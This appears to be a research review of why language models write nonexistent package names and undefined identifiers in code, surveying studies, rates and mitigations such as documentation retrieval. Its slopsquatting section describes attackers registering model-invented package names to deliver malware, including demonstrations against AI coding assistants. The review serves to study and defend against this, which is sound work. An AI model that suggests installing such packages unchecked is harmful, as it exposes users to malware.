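For most libraries, the import name also works in the install command, as with `import numpy` and `pip install numpy`. A model that extends this pattern to OpenCV, which is imported as `cv2`, names a package that doesn't exist. The Python Packaging User Guide warns programmers against the same shortcut, because the package they get may be unintended or even malicious.

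The two kinds of name also make hallucinations hard to count. A researcher who looks up every imported name on PyPI will count `import cv2` as a hallucination, even though the code is correct.

### The 2024 baseline

The first large study was *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm.

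Because imports don't reliably identify packages, the researchers collected package names in three other ways. They read any install commands in the output, asked the model which packages its code needed, and asked it which packages would be useful for the original task. They then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

The models mentioned 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, 3.59%, and the lowest rate among open models was 13.63%.

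Models often repeat the names they invent. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens didn't lower the rate of invented names, so an invented name is often the model's most likely answer. But some of the repetition may come from the sampling settings, because the models generated package names with almost no randomness in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't specify whether this was also true of the reruns.

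### The 2026 replication

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The figures here come from the paper's fourth version, published in November, which lowered every model's reported rate by about a fifth. Earlier articles, such as 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴* ("Ghost Dependencies"), give the higher figures.

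The largest correction concerned import names. Churilov took names from both import statements and install commands. In the new version, a Python name that appears only in imports doesn't count as a hallucination if a published list links it to a real package. For example, `cv2` isn't counted if it appears only in `import cv2`, but a single `pip install cv2` makes it a suspected hallucination. This rule removed between 144 and 207 mentions per model.

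Churilov then looked up the remaining 2,464 names in the live registries instead of the outdated package lists used in earlier versions. A name counted as absent only if two separate lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A package that did exist counted as real only if it was created before the model's answer. If it was newer, the model had invented the name and somebody had registered it afterwards.

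Other studies define hallucinated packages differently. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts packages that first appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff, since the model can't have learned them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that earlier work had overstated Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points by counting standard library modules as invented packages. Churilov checked for this mistake and found no such modules among the candidates.

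The table gives the corrected rates in percent. The last column is a recalculation of the second that leaves out refusals.

| Model | Package mentions that are hallucinated | Answers with a hallucinated package | Refusals | Answers with a hallucinated package, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 | 3.4 |
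| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst of the five models by mentions but best by answers. A refusal names no packages, so it doesn't affect the first column, but it counts as an answer without a mistake in the second. Without refusals, GPT-5.4-mini falls to third by answers. The order still differs from the first column because some models name more packages per answer. Sonnet named about 1.1 and GPT-5.4-mini about 0.7, so Sonnet had more chances to get one wrong.

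"Refusal" here also covers empty replies and the reply "none", which may be reasonable for a Stack Overflow question that needs no code. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money, so its results may not reflect normal use.

All five rates by mention lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the commercial average of 5.2% from the earlier study, so the best models have barely improved on this measure. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, has a rate far below the earlier study's 21.7% average for open models. But it is also much larger than any of those models, so its result doesn't show that small open models have caught up.

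The two studies are a little hard to compare, because Spracklen and colleagues asked models to list packages and Churilov did not. This difference may not matter much, since 3.77% of the Python install commands that GPT-4 Turbo wrote unprompted named a package that didn't exist, close to its overall Python rate. A bigger concern is that the newer models may have seen the prompts in training, because the prompts have been public since January 2025. That would make the 2026 rates too low.

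### Why do different models invent the same names?

Churilov found 2,282 different invented package names, of which 104 came from all five models. These 104 make up less than 5% of the names but 42% of all hallucinated mentions (2,699 of 6,363).

The 2026 data fit a pattern in which most invented names are rare and specific to one model, while a few shared names keep coming up. This would reconcile them with older results that seem to conflict. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used prompts from real chatbot conversations, concluded that newer models tend to make one-off mistakes instead of converging on the same package.

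Churilov suggests two causes for the shared names, one of which is shared training text. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a library by its import name or a nickname, and AI companies train on much of the same public text, so their models learn the same wrong name. If this is the cause, a fix by one company wouldn't affect the others' models.

The other reason is that models extend naming conventions too far. OpenTelemetry, a set of tools for monitoring programs, has an npm package called `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. Claude Haiku 4.5 used this package in an answer that also used `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which follows the same pattern but doesn't exist. Similarly, programs written with the web framework Ember correctly import `@ember/service`, which looks like the name of an npm package, but Ember ships that module only inside its main package, so there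 is nothing to install under that name.

Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. Counting how often the 104 names appear in public tutorials would test the first explanation fairly directly, but Churilov didn't do this.

Naming conventions might also explain a reversal between the two studies. In 2024 the models' average hallucination rate was higher for JavaScript packages (21.3%) than for Python ones (15.8%). In 2026 every model had a higher rate for Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Churilov proposes that Python's less uniform names leave more ways to combine familiar parts wrongly. Part of the 2026 gap may instead be remaining counting error that affects only Python. The list of import names used to correct the Python counts covers only about 1,157 common ones, so a correct import of a rarer library can still count as a hallucination.

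Spracklen and colleagues tested several other possible causes on the invented Python names:

- **Deleted packages:** only 0.17% of the names had belonged to packages that PyPI once listed and no longer does.
- **Small misspellings:** 13.4% were within one or two characters of a real package name, while almost half differed by six or more.
- **Other programming languages:** 8.7% were valid JavaScript packages. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because npm contained about five million packages.

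Models also invent more packages when the topic is unfamiliar. All 16 models invented more Python packages when the prompt concerned questions or packages that had become popular in the past year. Similarly, models make more mistakes with functions when the API is rare in their training data.

### Do attackers register the invented names?

An attacker can publish malware under a name that models tend to invent, an attack known as slopsquatting. Anyone who installs the package because a model suggested it gets the malware. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads, although both block some names and remove malicious packages they find.

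Churilov found that 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 names the models invented in April 2026 had been registered by early November. One of these packages had contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22.

The 1.1% is not a rate of attacks, since researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect users, and ordinary developers may choose them as sensible package names. The study has no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had suggested, so it cannot show whether the invented names attract extra interest.

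Churilov had planned to keep the list of 104 shared names private but published it by mistake, and it stayed public for six months. In that time, one of the listed names was registered, as were 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect on registrations, but the groups were too small to reveal a moderate one.

The models also recommended at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the experiment, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries have removed that malware. The attackers may have chosen the names for reasons unrelated to model errors, such as their similarity to popular packages, so these cases don't show that anyone was exploiting those errors.

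Still, invented names reach real projects. 張 reports that in January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered `react-codeshift`, an npm name that coding agents kept writing, and that 237 GitHub repositories downloaded the package within weeks. The name combines two real ones, `react-codemod` and `jscodeshift`. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another demonstration, in which researchers exploited invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

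### Why is it not enough to check that a package exists?

The obvious precaution is to look up a name before installing it. This catches `cv2`, which isn't on PyPI, but it fails for `tabula`.

Python programs import `tabula-py`, a library for extracting tables from PDF files, as `tabula`. If a model turns that import into `pip install tabula`, pip finds a package of that name on PyPI. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, found that this package is an unrelated tool for formatting plain-text tables, last updated in 2012.

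The program then fails with a confusing error at `from tabula import read_pdf`, because the old `tabula` package doesn't have that function. Installing `tabula-py` as well doesn't solve the problem, since both packages use the same import name. tabula-py's *FAQ* tells users to uninstall `tabula` first. The old package is harmless, but a malicious one could run code during installation, before any error appeared.

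In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a tool that checks the packages in a model's code. They tested it mainly on two small open models, with many prompts designed to provoke invented names. The tool flagged 179 package mentions as hallucinated, but half of them named packages that already existed on PyPI, which Raj and Sahu describe as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

That description is probably wrong for most of them. The tool reads import statements as well as install commands, and 54 of the 90 flags in this half are for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. Each is the correct import name of a well-known library, apart from capitalization. The tool checks its list of import names only when PyPI has no package of that name, so it can flag a correct `import tabula`. The paper doesn't report how many flags came from install commands. `pil`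 is apparently the abandoned library that Pillow was copied from, so it is a predecessor rather than a lookalike.

Looking up package names in registries can also raise false alarms. Schipper collected all 34 packages that his coding agents had proposed to install in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was his own unpublished tool. This is one developer's experience, but it suggests that warnings may be false even when they are rare.

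Raj and Sahu found that a simple rule, which checks for listed maintainers and a link to a GitHub project, separated real packages from suspicious ones about as well as their machine-learning classifier. But many new and legitimate packages would fail this test, and an attacker could fill in convincing details. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) points out that a genuine package can still be unsafe if it depends on one that an attacker has compromised. Methods that train a model to unlearn invented names can have a related weakness. If they use the registry to determine which names are real, they treat a registered fake as valid.

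A recent change to Python's packaging rules could at least reduce accidental mix-ups. *PEP 794* (Cannon, 2025), since approved, proposed a field in which each package lists the names that programs can import from it. A tool could use this field to find `tabula-py` from `import tabula`. It might also find the old `tabula` package, or a malicious one that lists the same import name, so somebody would still have to choose the right one.

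## Where do undefined identifiers come from when the input holds the right name?

Models can also write undefined identifiers in place of names defined in the program itself, such as local variables, methods of the same class and functions in other files. A model can write a wrong name even when the right one is in its input, because the right name competes with names that are common in similar code. In large projects, the input often lacks the right name, and agents that could look it up don't always do so.

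### Visible names and missing names

Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, give an example in PyTorch. A class defines four layers, including one called `self.softmax`, and the model writes the function that applies them:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    x = self.linear1(x)
    x = self.activation(x)
    x = self.linear2(x)
    x = F.softmax(x)
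    return x
```

The model copied the first three layer names correctly but wrote `F.softmax` instead of `self.softmax`. `F.softmax` is very common in PyTorch code, where `F` is the usual short name for one of the library's modules. This file never imports that module, so `F` is undefined.

GPT-4o made a similar mistake in a study by Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* The task was to fix a C function that removes an item from a double-ended queue, and the prompt contained the whole file, including the declaration of the queue's fields. The fix required replacing `index` with `p` in one line. GPT-4o also changed `deque->first` to `deque->head` in the line above. "Head" is a standard term for the front of a queue, but this queue has no field with that name.

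Missing information can cause errors that look the same. In another task from this study, the models had to write a function that returns the size of a JSON object. The human programmer used the existing field `hashtable.size`. GPT-4o and Ministral3 called a function `hashtable_size`, and Qwen3-Coder used a field `hashtable.entries`, neither of which exists. The prompt included only one of the project's files, so it may have left out the definition of the hash table, in which case the models could only guess the name.

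A model can also copy a name into a place where it isn't valid. In a Java example from *PROBE* (2026), a test of code generation, the model declared `MOD` inside one method and then used it in another, where it was undefined. Stronger copying wouldn't have prevented this error. The second method had a parameter `m` that probably served the same purpose as `MOD`.

### Pointer networks

Early neural code models had a fixed list of words and couldn't write any name outside it. Programs repeat names within a short stretch of code, so a name missing from the list often occurs a few lines earlier. In *Code Completion with Neural Attention and Pointer Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) used a network that either generates a word from its list or picks a position in the recent code and copies the word there.

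A common way to write such a mixture is

p(w) = (1 − c) × p_pattern(w) + c × p_copy(w)

Here p_pattern(w) is the probability of the word w according to the patterns learned in training. The network computes p_copy(w) by spreading a total probability of 1 over the input positions and adding up the shares of those where w occurs. The weight c, between 0 and 1, determines how much copying counts, and the network computes it anew for each word. For a name outside the fixed list, p_pattern is 0, so only copying can produce it.

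Subword tokens offered another solution because they let a model write any name piece by piece. In *Code Completion using Neural Attention and Byte Pair Encoding*, Arkesteijn, Saldanha and Kostense (2020) set out to test whether subwords made the pointer network unnecessary. Today's large language models use subwords and generally have no separate pointer. They can still copy names from the input, because their attention layers pass information from earlier tokens to the prediction of the next one, but no component restricts them to those names.

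Subwords also let a model adapt a name as it copies. A plain pointer network could only repeat `getKey`, even where C# convention calls for `GetKey`. But a model that can adapt names may also change one that it should leave alone. *LLMigrate* (2025), a system for translating code to Rust, wrote the type name `inode` as `Inode`, which was wrong even though Rust programmers normally capitalise type names.

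### Why a common name can win

The mixture formula also gives a simplified picture of how GraphCodeBERT's decoder could write `Name` where the Java source had `getKey()`. Current models have no single weight c, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose that, in C# code of this kind, learned patterns give `Name` a probability of 0.40 and `GetKey` only 0.02. Copying, with the capital letter adjusted, gives `GetKey` 0.90 and `Name` 0. If both sources count equally (c = 0.5), the right name wins:

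GetKey: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.46

Name: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.20

If copying counts for only a quarter (c = 0.25), the common name wins:

GetKey: 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.24

Name: 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.30

In the second case, the input still raises `GetKey` substantially, from 0.02 to 0.24, but not enough to overcome the pattern.

This could also explain why the same model translated `getValue` correctly on the same line, since `GetValue` is a common method name in C#. If `GetValue` and its strongest alternative each get a probability of 0.20 from patterns, then even with c = 0.25, `GetValue` ends up at 0.375 and the alternative at 0.15. Copying errors should therefore be most likely where a program uses an unusual name for something that usually has another one.

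Random sampling adds further errors. With c = 0.5, a model that always picks the most probable name writes `GetKey`, but one that samples at random writes `Name` one time in five. Raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. When Ding and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of completions with an undefined name rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, so most of these errors don't depend on a high temperature.

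### How often do models write undefined names?

Ding and colleagues tested CodeGen, a family of open models, on 100,000 Python functions from projects newer than the models' training data. They gave the models each file up to the start of the function's body and had them write the body ten times. They then checked the results with Pyflakes, a tool that finds errors in Python code without running it, and excluded errors already present in the input.

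About 4.3% to 4.5% of completions contained an undefined name, whether the model had 350 million or 16 billion parameters. The largest model solved 32% of HumanEval problems and the smallest solved 13%, so better programming ability did not reduce the rate of undefined names. Larger models used fewer undefined variables but more undefined functions.

Some of those functions may have been defined further down the file. The models received only the code above the gap, and the check ignored the rest of the file, so it would have counted these functions as undefined. Pyflakes also doesn't check whether an object has a given field or method, so it would miss the Python equivalent of `deque->head`.

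Apart from code cut off by the length limit, only 0.1% to 0.2% of completions had syntax errors. Undefined names were more than 20 times as common. Guo and colleagues proposed a decoder that follows the language's grammar, which would have addressed syntax errors, the rarer problem.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors in short, self-contained programs. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied solutions to programming-contest problems that models wrote from scratch, so no project files could be missing from the prompt. The table gives the number of errors in C++. Each model wrote at least 8,255 programs, five for each of 1,651 problems.

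| Model | Undeclared variables | Undeclared functions | All compilation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 160 | 199 | 2,486 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100 | 70 | 1,211 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 95 | 80 | 1,019 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40 | 74 | 970 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11 | 17 | 347 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 11 | 571 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 1 | 3 | 102 |

The table leaves out a related error, in which the model uses a correct name without the import that defines it. This accounted for 532 of Gemini's 571 compilation errors but only one of gpt-oss's 102.

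Across all languages, undeclared variables made up 4.4% of compilation errors on the easiest problems and 9.1% on the second-hardest group. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of variables and function calls in harder problems.

When the models received the error message and tried again, only 5.3% of the programs with an undeclared variable then passed all their tests, compared with 12% to 15% for most other types of compilation error. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that fixing a variable requires working out how the rest of the program uses it. Another possible reason is that these errors occur more often in hard problems, which a model may fail even after correcting the name. The error message may also help little. *RepoTransAgent* (2025), which describes a system for translating code within a project, notes that a compiler may report only that it can't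 find a symbol, without indicating the right one.

Undefined names are more common in edits to real projects. Chong and colleagues gave three models 212 small changes to make, taken from eight open-source C projects. The prompt included the affected file, and each model had one attempt per change. The researchers found 31 undeclared identifiers in GPT-4o's code, 50 in Ministral3's and 20 in Qwen3-Coder's. Qwen3-Coder's count is low partly because it returned empty or incomplete code for 44 of the changes. The human versions had none, which is expected because developers had already accepted that code into the projects.

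In code translation, the available figures cover compilation errors in general. *Evolving Triple Knowledge-Augmented LLMs for Code Translation in Repository Context* (2025) reports that compilation errors made up 79.3% of failures when the model received retrieved information, compared with 94.8% for plain models in an earlier study. These are shares of failed translations, so they don't show how many translations failed to compile. The retrieved information sometimes lacked the details needed to correct the model's mistakes.

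### De-Hallucinator: using a wrong guess to find the right name

When the right name is in another file, the obvious remedy is to put it in the prompt. Eghbali and Pradel (2024) developed a method for this in *De-Hallucinator*, at a time when many models could read only a few thousand tokens. The 50 Python projects they sampled averaged almost 490,000 tokens, so a system had to choose what to include.

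They first examined how often missing project knowledge might be the problem by picking five functions from each of ten Python projects and having CodeGen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, write each function's body from the code above it. Thirteen of the 50 results were correct. Of the other 37, 22 (59%) lacked at least one API use that appeared in the original function. Not all 22 necessarily contained an undefined name, because a model can also miss an API use by calling a different function that exists or by rewriting the functionality.

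Their main example is a function that should return the documents most relevant to a keyword. The unfinished function already fetches the documents that match the keyword. The model's first draft then sorts them by `x.score`, but the documents have no `score`. The project does have a function `relevance(document, keyword)`, but it is in another file that the model hasn't seen. De-Hallucinator finds it in four steps:

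1. Before any request, it lists the project's functions, classes and attributes, with parameters and short descriptions where available, and turns each entry into a vector.
2. The model writes a draft without extra information.
3. The system compares each line of the draft with the list and adds the closest entries to the prompt as comments.
4. The model writes the function again. The system can then repeat the search with the new draft.

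In the example, a search based only on the unfinished function finds `find_by_keyword`, which the function already uses. The draft is a better query because it sorts by `x.score`, which resembles sorting by relevance. When the prompt includes `relevance`, the model calls it instead of using `x.score`.

The paper marks `relevance(keyword, doc)` as the correct completion, but its arguments are in the opposite order from the definition in the prompt. Both are strings, so the mix-up wouldn't cause a type error.

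Eghbali and Pradel tested the method on 110 tasks for each of four models, excluding tasks that a model already completed exactly. The table gives the percentage of API uses that exactly matched the original code:

| Model | No project information | Search with the unfinished code | Search with the model's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| CodeGen 2B | 7.1 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
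| CodeGen 2.5 7B | 8.3 | 11.6 | 13.4 |
| StarCoder+ | 5.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Compared with giving the models no project information, the drafts raised exact matches by 24% to 61%, but the best model got fewer than one in seven right. Ordinary search accounted for most of the improvement in three of the four models. The scores use the best of several completions, which may explain some of the gain.

The main weakness was finding the right entry. Eghbali and Pradel checked 20 tasks per model by hand, and each set of tasks required 22 to 25 API uses. Even after three rounds, the prompt contained the right entry for only three to six of those uses. The right entry was usually missing because the draft was too different from the correct code. Simply adding more entries wouldn't solve this, since exact matches peaked at between 10 and 20 entries.

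The method did better at generating JavaScript tests with GPT-3.5. It repaired 63% more of the tests that had crashed on apparently nonexistent functions or properties than the original test generator did. The share of program statements covered by passing tests rose from 32.1% to 37.0%. A crash identifies the call that needs replacing, so the system could use that call as its search query instead of a whole draft.

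### Have longer prompts and agents solved the problem?

Current models can read much more of a project, and agents can search the rest. This should reduce errors caused by missing names, but results so far are mixed, and few studies count undefined names separately.

Giving models more context doesn't reliably help. In XREPOTEST, providing the whole file reduced API errors in Rust and Go but not in Julia or Ruby. In the study by Chong and colleagues, the files averaged about 1,300 lines when GPT-4o succeeded and almost 5,000 when it failed. The largest files came from complex projects such as FFmpeg, so length may not have caused the failures.

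Agents still produced many undefined names in Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *FeatureBench* (2026), a set of 200 tasks that involve adding features to Python software or building them from scratch. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, solved about 11% of the tasks. The most common error in its failed attempts was `NameError`, which Python raises when a program uses an undefined name. The model also made errors by guessing what a component in another file looked like instead of opening the file.

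Zhou and colleagues created the tasks by removing working functions from real projects, so some of these `NameError`s may come from references to a removed function that the agent failed to restore, rather than from invented names.

Agents also lose track of names in projects they write themselves. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) attributes many failures to import errors, which often occurred because agents mismanaged the connections between their own modules. In *Towards Realistic Project-Level Code Generation via Multi-Agent Collaboration and Semantic Architecture Modeling* (2025), most errors on one of two benchmarks were import errors. Some of these have other causes, such as a missing file that marks a folder as a package.

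Agents miss names partly because of how they search. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) analysed more than 400,000 commands from agents working with libraries. Between 64% and 87% of their text searches were for strings that looked like identifiers, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. The agents were mostly checking names they already had in mind. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna didn't open the library at all in 24% of its attempts. If agents search project code the same way, a search for `score` won't lead them to `relevance`.

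A search system can instead follow the connections between functions. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) describes such a system and reports relative improvements of 12% to 43% over other retrieval methods on one benchmark and 4% to 99% on another. In one example, the function `iteratepath` needs `normpath` from the same file, but no import statement connects them, so a method that relies on imports can miss `normpath`.

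Agents in 2026 still overlook relevant code in very large projects. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 combinations of model and agent software on 100 major changes to projects that averaged 2.4 million lines. The best combination solved 14% of them. The most common problem, responsible for about a third of failed attempts, was that the agent found only some of the relevant modules. Different agents opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the human developers changed.

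Peng and colleagues then gave three agents a list of files and API specifications taken from the human solution. The share of tasks solved rose from 14% to 34% for Claude Opus 5, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The specifications included exact names but also revealed much of the design, so the names may account for only part of the gain.

Even an agent that finds the right definition may not use it. *Learning to Code with Context* (2025) lists calls to undefined methods among the recurring defects in its models' answers, along with cases in which a model retrieved the right code but didn't use it. It doesn't report how often this happened.

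## Does supplying the documentation fix unfamiliar APIs?

Putting an API's documentation in the prompt is the most direct remedy for an API that a model hasn't learned. With the right entry in the prompt, models often get two or three times as many calls right. But the search for that entry frequently returns the wrong one, which can make the model fail on a call it would otherwise have got right. Even with the right entry, models sometimes write the call they learned in training or make up a parameter.

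### Documentation retrieval step by step

Documentation retrieval means finding the relevant API entries and adding them to the prompt before the model writes code. Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, give an example with TorchData, a library for loading data. In slightly simplified form, the model has to complete the last line:

```python
datapipe = IterableWrapper([1, 2, 3])
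# Repeat the datapipe six times.
new_datapipe =
```

TorchData has a function for this, `cycle`, but a model trained before the library's release can't know that. A retrieval system supplies the missing information in four steps, and each of them can fail:

1. The system forms a query. It can use the comment, or it can let the model draft a call and search with the draft. This step fails if the query's words are too far from the documentation's, as "repeat" may be from `cycle`.
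2. The system ranks the library's API entries by their similarity to the query, using BM25 or an embedding model. In this example, the retriever listed `flatmap` first and `cycle` second, followed by `mux`, `header` and `concat`. A system that passed on only the first entry would have missed the right one.
3. The system inserts the best entries into the prompt. An entry usually has a signature, such as `cycle(count=None)`, a description of what the function does, and sometimes an example, such as `datapipe.cycle(2)`. If the signature is missing or out of date, the model has to guess how to pass the number.
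4. The model writes the code, ideally `datapipe.cycle(6)`. It could still choose `concat`, invent a parameter such as `times`, or ignore the entries and write a function it knows from another library.

### The first systems

Several systems from 2022 already had this design. The model in *Code Generation for Unknown Libraries via Reading API Documentations* could copy names from the retrieved signatures. It produced some names that were in neither its vocabulary nor the request, such as the method `get_loc`, while an ordinary model produced none. *DocPrompting* pairs a retriever with a code generator. Given a request to turn a line of Python into HTML with coloured syntax, the retriever finds the documentation for the pygments library and its classes `PythonLexer` and `HtmlFormatter`, and the generator uses both classes.

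Zan and colleagues designed a system for private libraries, which no public model has seen. Its retriever is an embedding model that matches the programmer's comment with API entries. They trained it on code that uses 31 popular public libraries, hoping it would also work on private ones. The code generator, which can be any code model, receives each retrieved API's name, signature and the first sentence of its description, followed by the problem.

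To get a private library with existing test problems, Zan and colleagues renamed public ones. Pandas became "Monkey", its `DataFrame` became `KnowledgeFrame`, and they reworded the documentation to match. NumPy became "BeatNum" in the same way. The table gives the percentage of problems that Codex, an early OpenAI code model with 12 billion parameters, solved in one attempt:

| Library | No documentation | Top two retrieved entries | Right entries |
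|---|---|---|---|
| TorchData | 7.16 | 17.98 | 25.03 |
| Monkey (renamed Pandas) | 1.47 | 1.92 | 3.58 |
| BeatNum (renamed NumPy) | 6.95 | 9.54 | 8.59 |

Supplying the right documentation entries more than tripled the score on TorchData but recovered very little on Monkey, a renamed version of Pandas. Codex solved 18.88% of the same problems under the real Pandas names. Monkey may be harder because it looks so much like Pandas that the model uses the familiar names instead of the new ones. The entries also had only one sentence of description and no example.

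Adding more documentation entries did not reliably help. CodeGen (350 million parameters) solved 6.72% of the TorchData problems without documentation, 8.72% with the first retrieved entry and 6.08% with the first five. Larger models gained much more from documentation than small ones. With the right entries, CodeParrot (110 million parameters) improved by less than one percentage point on TorchData, while Codex improved by 18 points.

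By 2024, strong models knew the common libraries well enough that documentation added little. But *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024) found that most retrieval methods improved results by 20.3% to 40.1% on a Python test restricted to the 20 least common libraries. These libraries are not all obscure, since they include sqlite3, which comes with Python, and Flask, a popular web framework.

### Which parts of an entry help?

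Jain and colleagues varied the contents of the documentation entry in CloudAPIBench, their test of calls to Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. They always gave the model, StarCoder2-3B, the entry for the right function, so search errors could not affect the results. In the "parameters" rows, the entry also includes the function's name.

| Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls (%) |
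|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80 |
| Name | 36 | 52.73 |
| Description | 79 | 53.22 |
| Parameters | 53 | 86.82 |
| Description and parameters | 95 | 87.14 |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75 |

A short list of required and optional parameters helped nearly as much as the full documentation, at less than a tenth of the length. The measure favours the list because argument values aren't checked. A test that runs the code might show more benefit from descriptions and examples.

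Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, using four less common Python libraries: Polars for tables of data, GeoPandas for geographic data, Ibis as a common interface to databases, and Ivy as a common interface to machine learning libraries. Each task gives the model a few lines of code with one call missing, along with the expected output. For example, if the code defines the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] and the output is [5, 7, 9], the missing call is `ivy.add(x, y)`.

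Without documentation, the four models averaged between 18% and 41%, depending on the library. Adding the top five documentation entries from a BM25 search to the prompt raised these averages by 83% to 220% in relative terms. On Ibis, for instance, the average rose from 19% to 57%, and reached 74% when the prompt contained only the right entry. With five entries, models sometimes chose a related function instead of the right one, such as `ends_with` instead of `starts_with`.

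Chen and colleagues concluded that code examples are the most important part of the documentation. When they deleted the examples, the pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. Much of this drop occurred because the search then returned the right entry in its first five results for at most a third of the tasks. But even when the model received the right entry directly, deleting the example lowered its pass rate from 79–90% to 56–84%. Deleting the description made little difference, and deleting the parameter list helped slightly.

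This result depends heavily on how they made the tasks. Each task came from an example in the documentation, and the documentation in the prompt still contained that example, so the model could often copy the answer. Chen and colleagues did this on purpose to find the upper limit of what retrieval can do. They also ran a fairer test on 133 Ivy functions, in which the documentation showed a different example of the same function. The table gives the pass rates in percent when the model received the right entry:

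| Model | No documentation | Full entry | Entry without example | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 74.4 |

Four of the five models did better without the example than with it, because they tended to copy details that didn't fit the task. In one case, the example used the setting `'VALID'` where the task needed `'SAME'`, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B copied `'VALID'`. After Chen and colleagues added four more examples, two with each setting, the model got the call right. Only the model trained to reason before answering benefited from the single example.

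Ivy's functions mirror those of well-known libraries such as PyTorch, so models may need examples less for Ivy than for other unfamiliar libraries. Still, the safest choice seems to be to supply each function's signature, parameters and description, along with several varied examples if they are available.

Chen and colleagues also planted errors in the documentation. When they added a false prefix to the function's name in the examples, changing `ivy.add` to `ivy.func_add`, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B gave 37% fewer correct answers on the four libraries, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gave only 5% fewer. For Pandas, a familiar library, the same error reduced GPT-4o mini's correct answers by just 1%. Adding a nonexistent parameter to the signature and the parameter list reduced the four models' correct answers by only 2% to 6%. Documentation errors therefore seem to do the most damage when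 the model has learned too little about the library to correct them.

### What happens when the search finds the wrong entry?

Jain and colleagues studied this by controlling how often the search succeeded. As in De-Hallucinator, the model's first draft of the call served as the search query, and the model then wrote the call again with one entry in the prompt. The retriever was set to supply the right entry exactly half of the time. These are GPT-4o's percentages of valid calls, grouped by how often the APIs appear in public code:

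| Method | Common APIs | Medium | Rare APIs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 | 66.40 |
| Always add one entry | 54.63 | 53.33 | 47.94 | 51.45 |
| Add an entry only when needed | 94.15 | 82.00 | 55.43 | 74.60 |

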